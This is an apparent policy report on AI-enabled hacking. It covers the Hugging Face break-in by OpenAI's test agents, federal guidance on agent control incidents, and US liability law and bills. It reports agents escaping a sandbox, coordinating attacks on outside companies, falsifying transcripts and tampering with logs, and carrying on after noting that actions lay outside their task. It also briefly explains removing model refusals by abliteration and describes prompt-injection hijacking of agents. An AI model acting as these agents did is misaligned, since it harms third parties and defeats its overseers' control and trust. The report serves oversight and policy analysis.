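An attacker does not need the best model if a cheaper one is good enough. The security company XBOW reported in August that mid-tier models, including GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, now performed strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks, according to *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026). Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that users can afford to give cheap models more time, which sometimes lets these models overtake the leading ones. He said that half a year before, an open model working on a long task "would just get lost."

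XBOW also found that newer models quickly surpass the previous best. GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 had done with it, which matters because outside attackers often can't see the code. XBOW sells automated security testing and has an interest in such findings, but the British tests had similar results.

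AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts help only if some succeed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell well short of completing The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes succeeds on the new ranges, at about $42 per successful run, according to Faisal. A criminal gang could easily afford to spend that much on each of many companies.

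### What the government can still do

Anthropic closed the GTG-1002 group's accounts. Moonshot can likewise monitor and ban people who use Kimi K3 through its own service, but not people who run a copy on a private server. Staged access also fails, because publishing the parameters gives defenders and attackers the model on the same day. Export controls ended public access to two Anthropic models in June, but no order can recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

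A model still refuses some requests after its weights are published, but users can soon remove the refusals by retraining the model or by finding and suppressing the part of its internal activity that produces them, a technique called abliteration. Removing them is often unnecessary. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI tried, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked an obviously criminal purpose.

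Removing dangerous material from a model's training data might be harder to undo. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The British results suggest that this achieved little. The model refused none of the institute's tasks and matched Mythos 5, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming, and Moonshot was working hard to improve the model's programming ability.

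Restricting publication would be the most direct remedy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that government bodies recognize it as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Congress could create such a mechanism for American developers, but it would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. A rule that stopped only American companies from publishing would remove American competition for the Chinese models that now lead the field.

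Such a rule would also have drawbacks. Open-weight models let a hospital analyze its own network without sending the data to an outside company, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fend off the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller countries in case they lose access to American models, as allies did in June. Washington strengthens the case for relying on open models each time it cuts off a closed one.

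Banning Chinese models from federal networks would protect agencies from easily hijacked AI agents, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models in attacks.

Three more promising options do not depend on controlling the files. One is faster testing. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for up to 11 days before the date it had promised to publish the model's parameters, and CAISI and AISI reported their first results four days before that date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* set a similar interval of 12 days in October. Testers can use such intervals to warn defenders about the coming release, provided CAISI has enough staff and permission to publish.

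The government could also ask companies that rent out computers to check who their customers are and respond to reports of attacks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is almost 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, so most people who want to run such a model must rent powerful servers. NIST's draft misuse guidance already suggests steps for cloud providers. These checks would miss spies with their own data centers and criminals who use stolen accounts or foreign providers, and smaller models will eventually do the same work on cheaper machines.

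The surest option is to repair software in the months before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in April, and by November anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, which came out in June. That gave the partners a head start of about seven months at most. Software makers were slow to use it, and CISA's new repair deadlines apply only to civilian federal agencies. Grants and technical help for the hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers that are slow to repair software would probably do more against open-weight misuse than another attempt to control models.

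## The Hugging Face break-in and the federal guidance on agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. The break-in showed what large numbers of agents can do to a real company, even though it was not malicious use. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on preventing and handling such incidents.

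### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On July 8, they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and they also found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some other internal data. They also used systems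 belonging to customers of two other companies as intermediaries.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The administration reportedly cleared its model family for broad release on the day these agents reached the internet. In the test, however, Sol ran without the safeguards that customers get, so the break-in is not evidence that the released product was unsafe.

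OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. By July 13, the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned much of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

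The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym online, and their reasoning indicates that they expected the automated grader to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's grader did not check for the intended flaw, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

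OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for answers more. The two explanations could both be true if the agents first went online for solutions and later turned to the grader.

Not every agent took part. Some wrote that the activity was unethical and left the message board. Others noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline.

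The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and used AI agents that were often unreliable to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Even so, the public evidence is much better than for the 2025 espionage campaign.

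### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as its technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to agents in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI finds that they have taken it over, repairs it and resumes testing |
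| July 8–13 | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the incident affected its own data |
| July 19 | An alert reveals agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases |
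| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week afterward. By then the attack had died down without OpenAI intervening. Many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

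Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In early July, the staff in charge of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen it in May. The response staff treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired the server.

### Incidents at other organizations

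A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents had acted against real people and organizations online in ten of 122 test runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute believes no real harm resulted.

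These agents did not escape, since the institute had given them internet access. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no real-time monitoring of the runs. It had also set them nearly impossible tasks. The institute is a skilled government tester, yet it made some of the same mistakes as OpenAI, so carelessness at one company is a poor explanation.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real organizations during tests. Some victims waited a long time to hear about it. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). It then took another month to tell the government, by emailing a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off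 Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

Some incidents involved no hacking. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September.

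The total number of incidents is unknown. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) cites a public database with 30 cases since 2022. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 alone. The database probably contains only a small fraction of the cases, since a developer that does not monitor its tests has nothing to report.

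### The connection to malicious use

Nobody at OpenAI meant to do harm, and the usual remedies for misuse, such as closing accounts, would not have helped because the agents had no outside user.

The incident still matters for policy on misuse because a criminal could deliberately cause what happened here by accident. In the 2025 campaign, people planned how to divide the work and approved the main steps, whereas OpenAI's agents divided the work and chose the target themselves. OpenAI warns that others may use such groups of agents on purpose as similar models spread. Experts told Defense One (2026) that future AI-enabled hacks could make the July incidents "look quaint".

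A criminal gang could not easily repeat the attack today. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many run for days, which takes far more computing power than most gangs can afford. A government could afford it, and cheaper models will lower the cost for everyone else.

The incident also showed that testing for misuse can be dangerous, because testers who reduce a model's safeguards create the kind of agent they are worried about. Executive Order 14409 commits federal agencies to more of this testing, so the NSA and CAISI need good containment as much as OpenAI does.

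A victim cannot tell whether an attack is a crime or a test that has escaped containment. Hugging Face had to find the intruders, remove them and replace stolen login details before it could learn that the attack was an accident.

The White House responded in the autumn. Its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting these incidents. The three agencies published their guidance the next day.

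### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in control. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so an action can breach them even if nobody specifically forbade it.

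The definition excludes hijacking, such as when an instruction hidden in a newsletter makes Maria's email agent forward her files. But it would be a control incident if Maria asked for a document and the agent, finding that she had no access to it, logged in with a colleague's password from an old email, even if nobody outside the company noticed. If the agent had collected the password but a filter had stopped it from logging in, the company might record a "near-miss", an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

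The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. The visa applications were probably only a control incident, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Unauthorized payments or movements of machinery can also be control incidents.

This definition excludes criminals who direct their own agents, so the guidance supplements NIST's draft on misuse. The distinction may be hard to apply at first, because a developer that sees one of its agents attacking a third party may need days to find out whether someone hijacked it. The developer's first steps have to be the same in either case.

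The agencies also define "control incident" inconsistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) defines control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance includes incidents that never affect an outsider. The broader definition is better because the agents' behavior inside OpenAI in May and June was the best warning of what they did in July.

### The ten practices

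The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, and the NSA urges all organizations that use AI to adopt it. Its practices build on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance and fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practice | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls | A shared service let separate agents communicate and reach the internet |
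| Prepare | 2. Get staff and the organization ready | On-call staff let the June run continue |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence | Surviving messages and transcripts made the later investigations possible |
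| Respond | 6. Limit and shut down the activity | OpenAI began on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; no US federal law clearly required notice |
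| Report | 10. Share information publicly | A first notice appeared on July 21 and a full report on August 26 |

The advice on preparation is that developers should give agents only the access they need, use infrastructure once and then discard it, and restrict communication between agents. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They should also decide in advance how serious each kind of incident is, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report problems.

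Hoefer reports that later stages involve tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of root causes and a written review of each incident. Johnson adds that executives should hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The guidance also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

Near-misses are useful to learn from because they happen more often than disasters and do less harm. If five developers each reported that agents had started leaving messages for one another on shared services, testers could look for this behavior everywhere before another company suffered a break-in.

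### Which practices would have mattered in July

The case for Practice 7 is the strongest. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests within two days, but it had not understood how the agents were cooperating. A serious attempt to verify containment would have included letting capable agents try to escape from a copy of the test environment with no route to the internet. That exercise might well have revealed the new way out before real testing resumed.

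Better preparation could have ended the problem even earlier. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders had already connected the suspicious activity to ExploitGym. They apparently had no clear rule to stop the activity when agents used a message board to get around their limits. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most severe alerts that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

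Monitoring would also have helped, though perhaps less than OpenAI suggests. The company says its current software for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is optimistic. And as the June alert showed, a warning is useful only if someone acts on it.

Among the technical controls, restricting communication between agents would probably have helped the most. Without the message board, 700 agents could not have pooled their discoveries. It is less certain that limiting agents to a short list of approved connections would have worked, because OpenAI had approved the service they misused.

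The guidance also recommends clear instructions about the limits of a task. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. This result does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. Several agents identified their actions as outside the task and continued, so instructions alone would not have been enough. Clear instructions might have helped more at the British institute, which had not prohibited the behavior.

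The three reporting practices might have shortened the confusion after the break-in, though they could not have prevented it. During its investigation, Hugging Face found an internet address belonging to OpenAI. With a known contact for such reports, the two companies might have connected their cases before July 20.

The ten headings cover containment, monitoring and response, but they omit one important cause, the pressure to cheat on broken or impossible tasks. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, would reduce this pressure. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when they face such tasks. The British institute plans to design its tests to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. A future version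 of the guidance could include both ideas.

### Objections to the guidance

The practices are voluntary, and Fischer and Presta argue that companies still decide what to report, when and how. State laws in force or about to take effect require some reports, but they define a critical incident so narrowly that no known breakout has clearly qualified. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the European Union, whose AI law includes a reporting duty. European officials judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. No US agency has an equivalent basis for demanding more information.

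None of the three agencies can inspect a developer's test systems to see whether it follows the practices, so they depend on what the developer tells them. The record so far is discouraging, since the public first learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face and of Gemini's break-in through a journalist's question. CISA and the NSA could probably order federal bodies to adopt the practices for their own tests, which would at least set an example.

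The guidance recommends independent auditors, but critics told CyberScoop that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood, and that they would prefer established security firms. OpenAI hired one such firm, CrowdStrike, to check its technical findings, and used the nonprofits to study why the agents behaved as they did, which requires different skills. The more serious problem is that OpenAI chose all its investigators and set the scope of METR's work, excluding the earlier warnings and OpenAI's own response. A reviewer chosen by the government could have examined both.

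Parnes's complaint about victims is only partly fair, because the guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from outsiders. But a developer can warn a victim only after noticing the incident, which took 54 days in the Australian case. Victims also need to detect and stop fast-moving agents on their own. CISA has begun to address this need with separate advice on containing such intrusions faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*), but neither that advice nor the guidance provides money for cleanup.

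Companies may keep their reports short for fear of lawsuits, and banks may avoid the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for the same reason. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Congress could encourage candor by protecting near-miss reports from use in court. Companies would still be liable for the harm itself, so victims would lose nothing.

### Revision and commitments

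The best argument for voluntary guidance is that agencies can publish it quickly. They published this guidance 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, while CISA's binding rule on reporting cyberattacks was still unfinished in June. The document is labeled version 1.0, and the agencies expect its details to change as new technical solutions appear. They left some hard problems for later, including a scoring system for severity and how to safely use AI systems to test controls on critical systems.

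Revising the guidance matters because agents find new ways around old controls. OpenAI's July repairs, for example, lasted about a day. A regulation that listed approved technical measures could be out of date before it took effect, and companies might keep following it because it was the law.

This argument applies to the technical practices, but much less to reporting. A duty to tell victims and the government within a few days of discovering an incident would not go out of date when models improve. Congress could make that duty binding and leave containment methods to guidance that the agencies revise.

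No developer appears to have publicly committed to the October guidance. The closest equivalent is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29, more than two weeks before the guidance came out. It calls for internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as morally binding, which suggests that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

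*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a path toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, have since set deadlines. They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Those auditors could use the ten practices as a checklist, but the companies would first have to agree to it.

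## Criminal law, liability and the bills before Congress

The agencies' October guidance is voluntary, so anyone who wants to punish a break-in by an AI agent, or recover the losses from one, has to rely on laws Congress wrote with human hackers in mind. The most important is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. It can be used against criminals who attack with agents, but it is hard to apply when a developer's agent breaks in without being told to. Most of the bills before Congress concern the developers.

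### What the CFAA requires

The basic crime under the CFAA is accessing a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what one's authorization allows, according to an Above the Law article on the Hugging Face break-in. "Protected" covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Taking data this way is a crime under the CFAA only if the access was intentional.

Most ordinary criminal statutes require less, according to Just Security: only that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Congress set a stricter standard for computer access in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the part of the law on obtaining information. It did not want to criminalize people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

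Other parts of the CFAA punish damage, such as deleting a victim's files. The most serious of these offenses requires intent to cause the damage. Lesser ones cover damage that a hacker causes recklessly or even by accident, but only if the break-in itself was intentional, not merely reckless.

### A criminal who directs an agent

A person who tells an agent to get into any hospital's systems it can and copy the patient records is guilty even if he types no commands on the hospital's server and learns which hospital it was only when the agent reports back. He wanted the agent to enter somebody's computer without permission, and federal law treats a person who willfully causes a crime like one who commits it directly. If the agent fails, he is still guilty of an attempt. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, also sees no difficulty in holding a human liable for knowingly exploiting a flaw to get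 into another organization's systems.

The agent's independence matters more when the agent does something worse than its user wanted. If it also deletes the hospital's backups, prosecutors can easily prove that the user intended the break-in but may struggle to prove that he intended the damage. They might have to settle for one of the lesser damage offenses.

Agents can also make intent easier to prove, because users have to write down what they want. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. If they were ever tried, that lie would be good evidence that they knew they had no permission. Prosecutors can use a warrant to get such conversations from the developer. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own server, they have to seize the server instead.

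Finding and arresting the hacker is usually the harder task. American prosecutors have charged many hackers working for the Chinese state, but few have appeared in a US court.

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack. This can shift investigators and prosecutors to such cases, but an executive order cannot create a crime or lower the CFAA's standard of intent. It is unclear whether section 4 has led to any charges. Six months is a short time for a hacking investigation, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that prosecutors have ignored the directive.

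### When someone hijacks the agent

If Maria asks her agent to summarize her messages and a hidden instruction in one email makes it forward her company's payroll file to a stranger, she has committed no crime under the CFAA, because she intended only to get a summary.

The stranger intended a theft, but his conduct fits the law awkwardly. He only sent an email, and Maria's agent had her permission to open the payroll file. A prosecutor would argue that he used the agent as a tool to reach data he was not allowed to access. His lawyer would answer that he never entered the computer and that the agent stayed within its permissions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse parts that are open. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, because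 the file was never open to the stranger, but *Van Buren* did not involve a program that follows instructions in any text it reads.

The same uncertainty affects people who test AI systems by attacking them. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) describes a 2024 call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for good-faith testers, partly because it was unclear how the CFAA applied to generative AI. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue them.

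### When nobody told the agent to break in

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organizations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for incidents like these.

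A criminal case against OpenAI would be difficult. Its staff intentionally ran agents against practice targets that the company was allowed to attack, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. A company normally commits a crime through the people who work for it, so prosecutors would have to find an employee who intended the intrusion. Some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway, which would be damning evidence against a human employee. But an agent is not a legal person, and a court would have to go beyond existing precedent to treat its reasoning as the company's intent.

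The answer could change once staff know what is happening. A manager who watches an agent work its way through another company's server and lets it continue has chosen to allow the intrusion. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were getting around the limits of a test, but they apparently did not know that the agents would attack an outside company. A rule that depends on what staff know gives developers an unfortunate incentive to monitor their agents less, since closer monitoring makes it more likely that an employee knew.

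Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must prove a violation, including intent, and the act bars suits over negligent software design. Most victims of a break-in that nobody told an AI agent to carry out will therefore need another basis for a lawsuit.

### Lawsuits and the FTC

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group is suing under the state's computer-access law for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not seeking money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The court may have to decide whether a group that was not hacked itself can bring such a case.

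Victims who want compensation would most likely claim negligence, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. They would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. American judges sometimes consider it negligent to leave out a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

Suppose properly isolating a test network costs $500,000, and without isolation there is a 1% chance of a break-in that costs its victims $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so a judge might excuse the developer for not isolating the network. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, and skipping isolation looks careless. Each new incident makes the higher figure easier to defend in court, and after the summer of 2026 a developer could hardly claim that nobody expected agents to leave a test environment.

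Negligence law still has gaps. Many states limit claims by strangers who lost only money, without an injury or damage to physical property. Much of a hacked company's loss is the cost of investigators, new credentials and lost working time, which can fall under that limit. A product liability claim in the July case would face a different problem, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never sold.

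The FTC can act without a private victim. It has long used section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, against companies with poor data security. It could also use section 5 against a company that made false promises about safeguards or whose weak containment exposed people to serious harm. The main limit is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

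### The Senate hearing of September 30

A day after the California suit, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the witnesses included Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos.

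Hawley wanted AI developers to follow an ordinary rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm thought OpenAI might already be liable under negligence, product liability and consumer protection law, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. He asked for strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Intent would not matter in those cases. The change might not have helped Hugging Face, because the harm it suffered could count only if Congress defined critical infrastructure broadly.

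Painter testified that the agents had spent days hiding their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs. Hobbhahn called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, not only at release. He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off models were from communicating in ways people couldn't follow, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

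Being able to read AI agents' reasoning matters for the law as well as for safety, because investigators reconstructed the agents' motives in July largely from what the agents wrote. If that reasoning were unreadable, a court would have much less evidence of their motives.

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that the US would lose ground if it slowed down and China did not. But Senator Gallego doubted that a government that censors its internet so heavily would let agents operate freely in its economy. The fear of falling behind is a better argument against a pause than against the measures the witnesses discussed, because isolating a test network or filing an incident report takes little time compared with training a model.

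Gaudette described the clearest example of malicious use, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker, who was on the utility's network, used an AI system that pointed him toward the machines that run the plant and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. He failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He asked Congress to update the law on sharing threat information and to give utilities one clear federal contact during an attack. House members had heard much the same request nine months earlier.

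### The House hearing of December 2

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint hearing on December 2, according to the committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Republicans mostly asked whether the government was using the laws it already had. Eric Burlison of Missouri listed the bans on fraud, theft and unauthorized access and wanted to know where they fell short before Congress wrote new ones. Democrats wanted new duties, and Maxwell Frost of Florida argued that companies could not call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own security (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

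Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist of the FTC, supported using existing law. He traced the break-ins to decisions by the people who designed the sandboxes, handed out the credentials and supervised the runs, and said courts and the FTC could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wanted mandatory tests for dangerous cyber abilities before release, incident reports to regulators, and access for independent evaluators.

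Chilson and Frost both blamed the companies rather than an uncontrollable machine, which put them closer together than their parties' positions suggest. According to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Chilson even allowed for a new duty to reduce grave risks from frontier AI if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid them. The two disagreed mainly over whether the government should check a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong.

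Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, returned to the unfinished rule on reporting cyberattacks that a 2022 law requires CISA to write. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks wanted more organizations to use AI to detect and contain attacks, because people alone cannot keep up.

A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled another hearing for December 10, on frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists witnesses from two security companies, a coalition that protects industrial systems, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, but none from an AI developer.

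### The main bills

Congress has passed very little law on AI. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The bills most relevant to agents and hacking are still proposals.

| Bill | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety framework, annual audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026; in committee as of September |
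| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Safety framework, incident reports, disclosure of automated AI research | Not announced | Civil penalties, amount not announced | Outline published November 19, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Government testing before release | Energy Department | At least $1 million per day | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
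| AI LEAD Act (Hawley, Durbin) | Reasonable care in developing AI products | Courts, mainly through lawsuits by people harmed | Damages | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million per day | Introduced July 2026; not passed |

The **FRONTIER Act** grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. LawAI, a legal research organization, reports that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months and that Trahan agreed to join him because of Mythos. The draft would have established CAISI by statute and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its reported budget, according to Axios' *What's inside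 the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties would fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and taken in more than $50 million. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they did. Every three months, they would also send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including research models like the one at OpenAI.

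The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by an organization licensed by the Commerce Department. An assessor would lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a strong reason to report problems to their clients. Commerce would still have to decide what counts as independence, such as whether an assessor may accept free use of a developer's models, as METR did in July.

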